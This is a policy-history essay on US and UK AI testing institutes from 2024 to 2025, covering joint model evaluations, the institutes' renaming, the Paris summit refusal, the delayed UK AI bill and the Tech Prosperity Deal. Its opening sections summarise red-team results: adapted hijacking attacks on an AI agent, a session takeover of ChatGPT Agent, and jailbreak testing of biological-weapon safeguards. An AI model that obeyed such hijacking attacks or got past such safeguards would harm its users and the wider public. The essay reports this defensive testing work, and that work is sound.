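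The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. American and British red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, then developed new attacks for this model. When they tried these on tasks they had not used during development, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in other simulated settings, including a travel service and a bank. In a separate experiment with five harmful tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

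The jump from 11% to 81% shows how much a standard test can understate a risk when nobody adapts it to the model. It is less clear how much of the jump depended on the two countries working together. CAISI did not separate the British contribution from the American one, and there was no American-only team for comparison. Still, the British institute had already designed its own attacks in the Claude test. It probably contributed more here than in the 2024 reports, where the institutes could have produced most of the same scores working separately.

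### Fixing weaknesses in 2025

Both institutes had new names by 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of a different kind of work the institutes had done for them. The accounts describe weaknesses that government staff found in the companies' protections and what the companies did about them. They include few scores and no full list of tests.

The two bodies did separate work with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the system, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining these with a hijacking attack, they could take over the agent's session about half the time, which would have let an attacker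 impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the British testers much deeper access than ordinary customers have, including unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed. The two teams met roughly once a week. The testers attacked the system, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. They wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforces its rules, or how it trains its monitoring systems. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially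 stronger by the end.

Anthropic had both bodies test the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave them several versions of the system to test before and after the models' release, and was in daily contact with them at critical times. They found a range of weaknesses. In one case, Anthropic decided that patching the specific problem would not be enough and redesigned the structure of its safeguards. The company did not break down the findings by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether one team found weaknesses that the other missed.

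In late 2024 the testers concluded that Claude's safeguards would not stop a determined person, published the finding, and moved on to the next model. In 2025 they spent months working with the companies' engineers, who fixed the flaws the testers found. OpenAI wrote that ongoing collaborations like these "can go deeper and yield more value" than one-off evaluations before a release. The evidence mostly supports this claim, since the 2025 accounts include several examples of fixes and the 2024 reports include none. But OpenAI also had an interest in making it, because a continuing private relationship is more comfortable for a company than a published score.

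This progress came with less public information. In 2024 government staff published their methods and numbers, including embarrassing ones, while in 2025 the companies chose what to disclose about their own weaknesses. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed report on how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how serious the remaining problems were. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written after the British institute was renamed, reported that the institute had published performance tests for only two popular models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

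The governments described the same work in different terms. Britain's AI Security Institute said in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the work showed the value of "UK-US partnership on AI security". NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published on 25 September 2025, credited the British institute as a partner but emphasised the task President Trump had given the American side of protecting American companies and their innovations from security risks. The joint technical work had survived a change of government in both countries, and by then each side could justify it as security policy.

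### Did a test ever change a release?

No public evidence shows that a joint test delayed or stopped the release of a model. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before 22 October 2024, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The release may have been reasonable, since models with similar weaknesses were already on the market and the hacking and biology scores were unremarkable. Both reports carry a disclaimer that their results do not indicate whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release".

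Customers could not have used the results to decide whether to trust the models on launch day, because the Claude report appeared four weeks after that model's release and the o1 report 13 days after o1's. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* stated that the joint testing had taken place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also mentioned the institutes' evaluations but noted that it did not include them.

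In January 2025 TIME concluded that UK AISI, which often kept its results private, had not yet proved that its tests could make AI systems safer. TIME also pointed out that the British government had reasons not to antagonise companies that could expand or withdraw their business in the country. A company could therefore have delayed a launch without either side disclosing it, though it would have had some incentive to advertise a delay made for safety reasons.

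The September accounts answer part of TIME's criticism by showing that government testing changed the safeguards on widely used products, but they do not support broader claims. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* states that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. OpenAI itself mentions more than a dozen reports, covering both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and says that some led to various fixes, but it does not claim that every problem was fixed by launch. It also notes that some of the failures would have been much harder for ordinary attackers to reach without the testers' special access.

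The repairs did not make frontier models secure in general. By May 2026 UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

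## January to August 2025: new priorities in London and Washington

While government testers worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the companies' safeguards in 2025, the British and American governments changed their priorities for AI. Between January and June, both countries' institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, both governments declined to sign the same international declaration, and Britain put off a promised AI law. A technology partnership also became part of the two countries' tariff talks in those months. British critics mostly blamed Donald Trump, but the order of events supports them on only some of these decisions.

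| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Britain publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order |
| 11 February | Britain and the United States decline to sign the Paris declaration |
| 14 February | UK AISI becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 27 February | Prime Minister Keir Starmer visits Trump in Washington |
| 2 April | Trump announces tariffs that include 10% on most British goods |
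| 8 May | The two governments agree terms for the Economic Prosperity Deal |
| 3 June | The US government announces that US AISI will become CAISI |
| 28 July | Starmer and Trump meet at Turnberry in Scotland |

### A plan for growth, a week before Trump

Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Labour. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told MPs he had commissioned it in July 2024, the month Labour won the election (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025).

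Clifford made 50 recommendations, most of which the government accepted. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*, they had three goals: to invest in the foundations of AI, to spread its use across the economy, and to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The measures included AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning permission and grid connections. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* also lists more public computing capacity, a National Data Library and a council to deal with AI's demand for energy.

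Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in his foreword to the UK Government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, described a move from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The government still planned to propose some regulation, but it now also had a building programme that needed chips, cloud services and capital. American companies were the obvious suppliers of all three, so Britain would have had a commercial reason to court Washington whoever was president.

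A week later Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Companies no longer had to share their test results with the US government, so Washington, like London, now relied on their consent. US AISI survived for the time being, but Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that the institute's head had stepped down and that its future looked uncertain.

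### The refusal in Paris

The AI Action Summit in Paris was a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. On 11 February, 61 countries and regional blocs signed its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The signatories included China and India but not Britain or the United States.

A British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Trump, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The BBC reported both statements in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

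The United States gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette reported. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and said that governments should put growth ahead of safety.

Britain and the United States gave almost opposite reasons for refusing. Britain complained that there was too little in the text about danger, while Vance objected that governments were talking about it too much. CSIS takes these explanations at face value and writes that the countries declined "for very different reasons".

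Others found the British explanation unconvincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the declaration the government could disagree with. Most summit declarations are vague, and governments usually sign them and ask for more next time, so vagueness is also an odd reason to refuse. Britain signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no objection to the summit itself.

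UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, including Britain's, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. The official explanation may still have been true, but ministers knew that signing would separate them from Washington in the same week that they were trying to avoid a trade fight with it.

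### What left the British institute's remit

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer links with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

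Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 mostly support both statements. Neither report included a test for bias, so the joint programme lost little when the government removed bias from the institute's remit.

The remit did narrow, however. In 2023 the government had listed effects on society, including manipulation and bias, among the four areas the institute would evaluate. In 2025 it announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been one of the four areas, and in Paris Vance had just promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship". Ministers probably wrote the sentence with American readers in mind, though no published document confirms this.

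The announcement also left out loss of control, another of the original four areas, but Kyle brought it back ten days later. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He promised to share the institute's research with allies. He also said that the prosperity promised by the Action Plan would be impossible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents", as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records.

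The American research group AI Now was unhappy about the defence connection. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it warned that using frontier models in defence and national security could itself create security risks, because the models are vulnerable to cyber attack. An institute that works with military scientists may find it harder to criticise the armed forces' use of AI. But it also gains access to secret knowledge about weapons, which was one of the original arguments for having a government tester.

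On the day of the renaming, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services and scientific research. A new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it, and the government wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. Anthropic, whose models Britain tested, was now also a partner in the country's plans for growth.

### The AI bill that did not appear

Labour's promised AI bill would have addressed the institute's main weakness, its reliance on companies' voluntary promises to submit frontier models for testing before release. Making companies keep those promises was one of the bill's main purposes, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* (Jackson, 2025). Most of the companies are American, so the bill would have imposed legal duties on businesses that the new US administration wanted to free from regulation.

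In November 2024 Kyle said that he would legislate within the next year. On 10 February 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government remained "committed to bringing forward legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 10th February 2025*, 2025). The next day, when Britain declined to sign in Paris, an MP asked him whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected the drafting of the bill or the British institute's partnership with its American counterpart. Vallance answered that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like. He added that the British institute was carrying on as before, but said nothing specific about the Americans (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025).

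Vallance still intended to legislate for frontier models and give the institute a basis in law, but he would not say when. By 29 April he was telling lawmakers that the law would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, systems that would match or far exceed human abilities across most tasks. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this as a sign that the government would hold the bill back for more advanced technology than people had expected. If so, the bill might not have covered the models UK AISI was testing that spring.

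Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, suspected American influence. Her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill was missing because Vance and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach to AI. Anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian in February that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Jackson reported both claims and the department's answer that it was still refining its proposals and would consult the public in due course.

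The anonymous sources are the most direct evidence that Washington's views delayed the bill. They came from inside the governing party and described a motive as well as a delay, but outsiders cannot check how close they were to the decision. Labour's slow progress before Trump took office may also explain part of the delay. The party had promised the law in July 2024 and had not begun a consultation by his inauguration six months later.

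Vallance's argument shows how the US could have influenced British policy without asking for anything. He told the MPs that it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke regulation, because AI is a global business. Trump had just abolished the American reporting rule, so a British law on frontier models would have been more of an outlier in February than in December.

The bill had still not appeared by September, when the PoliticsHome opinion piece *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* urged Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, to deliver it.

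### How technology entered the tariff talks

Starmer visited the White House on 27 February, and he and Trump agreed to seek a trade deal. A few weeks later, Peter Mandelson, a former Labour minister who had become ambassador to Washington in February, explained what Britain wanted in an opinion article in The Hill, *Tech partnership can make US, UK economies great again*. He wrote that the two leaders were looking beyond goods and services to "a full spectrum technology partnership", which had to be "at the heart of" any economic deal.

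The gains Mandelson hoped for included earlier diagnosis of disease, better drug discovery, personalised cancer vaccines, advanced data centres, nuclear technology and the world's first advanced quantum computer. He compared the partnership to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and to the 1962 agreement that gave Britain Polaris missiles. He wrote that governments should be alert to AI's dangers, but that too few were putting enough energy into its benefits. He did not mention the two institutes or their tests.

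Technology was also a convenient subject for British negotiators. The two countries had argued for years about food standards, and Britain makes too few cars and too little steel for their loss to matter much to the United States. In AI, Britain could offer good universities, a large market and light regulation, which the government wanted to promote anyway.

New US tariffs made the talks urgent. On 2 April Trump announced an additional 10% tariff on most imports from Britain, effective three days later. Steel, aluminium and cars faced a separate 25% tariff, according to the UK Government's *UK-US economic deal*.

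On 8 May the governments published five pages of terms for an Economic Prosperity Deal. The United States would let in 100,000 British cars a year at a 10% tariff and set up a quota on better terms for British steel and aluminium. Britain would remove its tariff on an existing quota of American beef and create new tariff-free quotas for 13,000 tonnes of beef and 1.4 billion litres of ethanol. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025) states that the terms are not legally binding and that either country can end the arrangement by giving written notice.

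The terms do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Only one sentence, in the introduction, mentions the technology partnership. In it, the governments say that "alongside" the trade document they are "continuing discussions toward a transformative technology partnership". BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by a transatlantic business group, traces the September deal to this sentence. The wording shows that technology talks had already started by 8 May and that the negotiators were keeping them separate from the trade negotiations.

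Several other terms affect the AI industry without naming it. The governments planned to:

- negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions"
- cooperate on export controls, which can restrict sales of advanced chips
- cooperate on screening foreign investment and on the security of technology suppliers
- coordinate against the "non-market policies of third countries", a phrase that diplomats usually aim at China

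Biden and Sunak's Atlantic Declaration of 2023 included similar plans for export controls and investment, so this part of the agenda began before Trump's second term. The two leaders also promised that year to work together on AI safety, but the 2025 terms contain nothing about testing models.

Chorlins (2025), a senior vice president at the US Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that the deal left the 10% tariff on almost all British goods in place. Britain also kept its Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The tax came up again in the trade dispute at the end of the year.

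### Mandelson and the state visit

Mandelson kept promoting the partnership through the summer. In May he called for the two countries to cooperate on AI to counter China and to avoid "stifling these transformative technologies through excessive regulation". He also admitted that Trump seemed "quite wedded" to the 10% tariff (LBC's *UK and US should cooperate on AI to counter China ‘threat’*). In July he told journalists that Britain was "benefiting from not being bound by European Union regulation" and could regulate technology responsibly while staying friendly to American companies (Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025)).

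Government papers released in November 2026 include a private letter that Peter Mandelson sent to Starmer on 21 July 2025, ahead of Trump's trip to his Scottish golf courses. Mandelson wrote that it was "vital" to use the trip to make progress on "landing an ambitious UK-US Technology Partnership" in time for the president's state visit in September. He suggested that Starmer mention Trump's "notable achievement" in getting his tax and spending bill through Congress. Cole (2026) quotes the letter in *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show*. Starmer met Trump at Turnberry a week later. The UK Government had announced that the main subjects would be the trade deal, the Middle East and Ukraine.

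Starmer dismissed Mandelson on 11 September over his relationship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The state visit began on 17 September, and the leaders signed the Tech Prosperity Deal the next day. In a farewell email apparently sent to embassy staff, Mandelson called the partnership "my personal pride and joy", according to Foxglove's *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026).

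While he was ambassador, Mandelson still owned a stake in Global Counsel, the lobbying firm he had founded. Its clients in mid-2024 had included OpenAI and the data analytics company Palantir, but neither appeared on the list of high-profile clients in the government's checks before his appointment. Foxglove, a British group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked ministers to explain how they had managed the conflict of interest. It did not show that the conflict had affected the deal.

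The papers show that Mandelson stayed in touch with Global Counsel. In late August 2025 an employee of the firm sent him notes on a draft lecture about Britain and America, and warned that it read like an "apologia of the Trump administration". Cole reports that Mandelson agreed to soften what he said about China.

Mandelson was probably the partnership's most energetic promoter, but he did not set its aims. The Action Plan already included the data centres, and Starmer had discussed a wider economic deal with Trump before Mandelson had been ambassador for a month. The talks continued after Mandelson's dismissal without visible delay.

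### US AISI becomes CAISI

On 3 June, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Despite this language, much of the work stayed the same. CAISI would remain inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Kyle had named almost the same dangers in Munich. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". His employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had campaigned to keep the institute funded and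 had reason to be relieved, but the joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic that summer supports his view.

CAISI's new tasks were mostly about competition. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems, and track the adoption of foreign AI. In the 2024 memorandum, the two governments had planned to work with other countries on international standards for safety testing, but Lutnick now wanted to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

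One of CAISI's tasks was to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This was especially awkward for Britain because Labour was still promising its AI bill, and if ministers introduced it, their institute's closest partner might have to lobby against it. The September deal kept the two bodies working together. It "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025).

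### Why Britain changed course

Observers have attributed Britain's shift to pressure from the Trump administration, Labour's plans for growth, the threat of tariffs, and a sincere judgement that security risks mattered most. A minister could have acted on all four. Labour's plans for growth explain the most, while Washington seems to have influenced the timing and wording of particular decisions.

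The dates support the growth explanation. Kyle commissioned the Action Plan in July 2024, more than three months before Trump won the election, and the government published it a week before he took office. The publication date is weaker evidence, because ministers had known since November who the next president would be and had chosen Mandelson as ambassador in December. They could have adjusted the plan's tone to suit Trump, but they could not have commissioned it for that reason. Its main ideas, such as more data centres and faster planning, also fit Labour's promise to make the economy grow. The same ambitions explain why Britain wanted a technology partnership, but not why it refused to sign a declaration in Paris that it mostly agreed with.

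Tariffs explain Britain's AI decisions in the spring better than those in the winter. The 10% tariff came after the Action Plan, the Paris refusal, the renaming of UK AISI and Mandelson's call for a technology partnership, so it cannot have caused them, although ministers may have feared something like it. The timing of the steel tariffs does fit the Paris refusal. Academics at Queen Mary University of London noted that the media had linked that refusal and the AI bill's delay to a wider effort to avoid tariffs and stay on good terms with Washington. But the May terms do not make tariff relief depend on Britain's AI policy. The concessions they list concern beef, ethanol and the security of steel supply chains. If Britain also made a concession on its AI bill, the terms do not record it, and the 10% tariff stayed in place.

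There is little evidence that American officials demanded any of these changes. No published document from January or February contains such a demand, and CAISI received its instruction to resist foreign regulation only in June. Mandelson's July letter shows that Britain was still seeking a technology deal. A government seeking a deal can anticipate what would annoy the other side without being told. Such anticipation would explain the odd sentence about freedom of speech and what the Labour sources said about the bill, and it would leave few documents.

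The institute's record supports the view that the new name reflected a sincere judgement about security. British ministers had worried about biological weapons since 2023, the testers had spent 2024 on biology and hacking, and the new name described that work fairly well. That view is harder to reconcile with the lack of an AI bill, since a government that cared most about dangerous models would have had good reason to want the power to inspect them. Vallance gave a partial answer: advanced companies wanted to work with the institute, and heavy regulation could kill a fast-moving technology. Relying on voluntary cooperation was reasonable as long as the companies and the US government continued to support it. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had introduced his own AI bill, disagreed with this approach. In February 2026 he was still telling ministers that "wait and see" was no longer acceptable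 (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

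## The text of the Tech Prosperity Deal

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Its full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, covers AI, civil nuclear power, quantum technology and smaller subjects such as mobile networks and research security. The word "safety" appears once, in the part on nuclear power.

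In the 2025 deal, the two governments called AI "the defining technology of our age" and then turned to its "limitless opportunities". Gina Raimondo had used a similar phrase, "the defining technology of our generation", when she signed the 2024 memorandum, but she followed it with AI's risks, according to the US Department of Commerce. BritishAmerican Business, the transatlantic business group, counted 27 commitments in the deal: eight on AI, eight on nuclear power, seven on quantum technology and four on other subjects. Only one commitment concerns the testing institutes.

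### The AI commitments

The governments were most specific about science. They planned joint research programmes between named agencies, including the US Department of Energy, the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research. The agencies would develop AI models and data sets for biotechnology, fusion energy and precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the patient. They would also work on automated laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human help.

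The same commitment covers shared computing. Both countries have public pools of computing power for researchers, and the governments intended to allocate some of it to joint projects through their existing review processes. A British cancer researcher with an American partner might get time on American machines this way, but the governments did not reserve any. BritishAmerican Business noted that the National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation had already signed a memorandum in 2023 allowing joint research proposals, and asked what the new programmes would add. It also wrote that the two countries had committed to "co-develop frontier AI models", which overstates the text. The governments had in mind scientific models for fields like medicine and fusion, not general-purpose systems like ChatGPT.

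NASA and the UK Space Agency would form a partnership on AI for space. Its projects would include "lunar and Martian foundational models", presumably large models of the Moon and Mars that scientists could adapt to many tasks. The focus on AI was new, though the two agencies had worked together on missions for years.

The governments intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to support the adoption of American and British AI. Sunak's government had called its own approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation" in 2023, so Washington did not simply impose the term. Neither government promised to pass or drop any particular law. But Labour had still not published its AI bill, and if it did, American officials could now quote the phrase against the bill.

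The lawyer Sarah Cameron wrote in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* that Britain had to stay pro-innovation without compromising its five principles for AI regulation, which include safety, fairness and accountability. She added that Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan called for regulation and assurance alongside innovation, but the memorandum did not. Some members of BritishAmerican Business worried instead that British AI policy risked stifling innovation, even though ministers had by then delayed the AI bill and taken "safety" out of their institute's name.

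The governments also planned to promote American and British AI exports "to offer the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The layers of this stack depend on one another, since models run on chips housed in data centres, and a customer that buys every layer from one country's companies may find it hard to switch later. On paper the commitment applies equally to both countries, but the United States sells all three layers at scale, while Britain's best-known companies, such as the chip designer Arm, cover only parts of the stack. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that with the deal the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack", and he did not mention British exports in the White House announcement.

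The commitment on data centres is weaker than the publicity suggested. The governments wrote in the introduction to the AI part that they would "collaborate closely in the build-out of powerful AI infrastructure", but in the list of commitments they planned only to explore opportunities to work together on secure infrastructure and to support new AI hardware. They named no site and set no target for computing capacity. The roughly £31 billion of company pledges is not part of the memorandum, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* noted the day after the signing. Britain also did not need the memorandum to ease planning rules for data centres, which it had begun to do before the deal.

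In the deal's one line on workers, the governments state that they intend to develop "the workforce of the future" and make sure that people in both countries benefit from AI. Both already had domestic training plans, including a British programme to train 7.5 million workers by 2030, and BritishAmerican Business could not tell what cooperation would add.

### Nuclear power, quantum computing and networks

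Nuclear power matters to AI because data centres use a lot of electricity, and developers in both countries want power generated near their sites. The governments wanted regulators to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one. They also planned to end their dependence on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028, which the White House said would bring Britain into line with American law. None of the nuclear commitments reserves power for data centres. The governments planned to use AI in fusion research, and in September 2026 they were preparing to sign further agreements on AI, computing and fusion, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

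Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to try to solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. The governments planned to use AI and supercomputers to develop quantum algorithms, and to set up a joint taskforce on benchmarks for quantum hardware and software. Buyers and researchers need a fair way to compare these machines, just as the AI institutes needed one for models. As of November 2025, BritishAmerican Business had found no details of how the taskforce would work.

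The governments planned to work together on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, through joint research on technologies such as "software for AI-enabled 6G" and in the bodies that set telecommunications standards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, and the British technology department announced a separate memorandum covering this work on the day of the signing. In their joint statement (NTIA, 2025), they repeated much of the main deal's wording and put more stress on supply chain security, but did not mention the main deal's trade condition.

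Research security means protecting research from theft and foreign interference. The two governments intended to share information about threats, help universities and companies deal with them, and lead allies to adopt similar practices. These plans cover AI and other sensitive technologies but include no specific measures for AI laboratories. The governments also planned to attract more private capital into critical technologies.

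### The institutes' clause and the 2024 memorandum

In the last of the eight AI commitments, the governments said they intended to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The table compares this clause with the UK government summary of the 2024 memorandum because the memorandum's full text is not public.

| | 2024 memorandum (UK summary) | Tech Prosperity Deal (institutes' clause) |
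|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of advanced AI | "Secure AI innovation" |
| Joint tests | A shared approach to evaluations, and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Not mentioned |
| Research | Technical research on AI safety | Better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and best practices in measurement and standards |
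| Staff exchange | The institutes would explore it | The institutes would exchange talent |
| Information sharing | Across all their activities, within the limits of laws and contracts | Not mentioned |
| Third countries | Similar partnerships, and international standards for safety testing | Not mentioned |
| "Safety" | 11 times | Never |
| "Security" | Once, in "AI safety and security" | Once, in UK AISI's name |

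The deal kept the partnership and the study of the most capable models, and it made the commitment on staff exchanges firmer. The study of these models was probably the most valuable part for Britain to keep, because it gave UK AISI a reason to continue working with its American counterpart, which had better access to American companies.

The largest loss was the plan for joint tests. The governments did mention evaluations in the introduction to the AI section, where they planned to use their expertise in measurement and testing "to enable adoption and advance our collective security". That sentence lists adoption before security. A test that helps a hospital choose a reliable product differs from one that checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The same staff could run both, but in a small institute they would have to divide their time between them.

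The governments also dropped information sharing between the institutes and AI testing with other countries from the 2025 text. Contracts with developers had already limited what the institutes could tell each other, and a new general promise would not have changed that. The loss of the international plans matters more. The governments still planned to lead allies on research security and to champion nuclear exports abroad.

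The main addition was metrology, the science of measurement, which suits NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Metrology can support safety testing as well as sales. The institutes had learned from their exercise with Llama that testers need common methods of measurement to compare results across borders.

The governments probably did not intend to cancel the 2024 memorandum. They wrote that nothing in the new text was meant to affect "any existing agreements" between them. A non-binding memorandum may not count as an agreement, but the institutes' recent work suggests that the old arrangement was still in use. A week after the signing, NIST described the two institutes' attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards as work to promote "secure AI innovation", a phrase also used in the deal. The new purpose was therefore broad enough to cover the institutes' most useful safety work.

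The White House used the word "refocuses" to describe the clause, but the signed text uses the weaker "advancing". The United States signed a similar deal with Japan on 28 October, and that text includes the stronger word. The clause in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) refers to "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) also used "refocusing" for the partnership with South Korea's institute, and gave measurement and standards as the new focus of both partnerships.

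British negotiators may have kept the word out, or the Americans may have thought of it only after the Chequers meeting. The British clause is closer to the earlier testing partnership than the Japanese one, which has no staff exchange and ties the study of advanced models to "continued AI adoption".

Some of the safety work missing from the text continued elsewhere. Cameron noted that since the Paris summit, UK AISI had built an international coalition to keep AI systems predictable and under human oversight, with members including Canada, Amazon and Anthropic. She thought Britain was looking for "a careful middle ground".

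### How the deal takes effect and how it ends

Like the 2024 memorandum, the deal creates no legal obligations. In January 2026, when a parliamentarian asked about its legal status, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan called it "a political and policy-level understanding between the two governments" (Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026)). The deal does not commit either government to spend money, so agencies must fund joint projects from their own budgets. Some had begun to do so by November 2025. Under one funding call linked to the deal, American researchers could apply for up to $500,000 to work with British quantum centres.

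Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK US Tech Prosperity Deal* concluded that the deal was no deal at all and called it "vague word salad". That is too harsh on the parts that name agencies and subjects, but it fits much of the text. BritishAmerican Business welcomed the deal but complained that the commitments lacked clear timelines and measurable targets, and that the text did not cover the flow of data between the two countries. The group had learned that the governments had shared some implementation guides with each other, and it asked them to publish the details. If the guides are specific, the actual programme may be more definite than the public text.

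The most important operating term, in Section III, is that the memorandum would take effect "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. Signing it at Chequers was therefore not enough to bring it into operation. The 2024 memorandum, by contrast, took effect on the day Donelan and Raimondo signed it.

The governments did not define "substantive progress" or say who would judge it. If Britain opened its beef quota and the United States cut its tariff on British cars, but the two sides were still arguing about digital trade, British ministers could claim substantive progress and American officials could disagree. The text contains no procedure for settling such a dispute, and no court could settle it.

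The negotiators had kept technology and trade separate in May, but Section III linked them, which gave the United States a way to use the technology deal as leverage in any trade dispute. Britain formally had the same right, but it had more to lose from a delay because it was asking for lower tariffs and its government had presented the technology deal as a triumph.

Japan's deal with the United States took effect once both sides had signed it. So did Sweden's, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026). Like the British deal, both are non-binding and commit no money, but unlike it, neither depends on progress in a trade deal.

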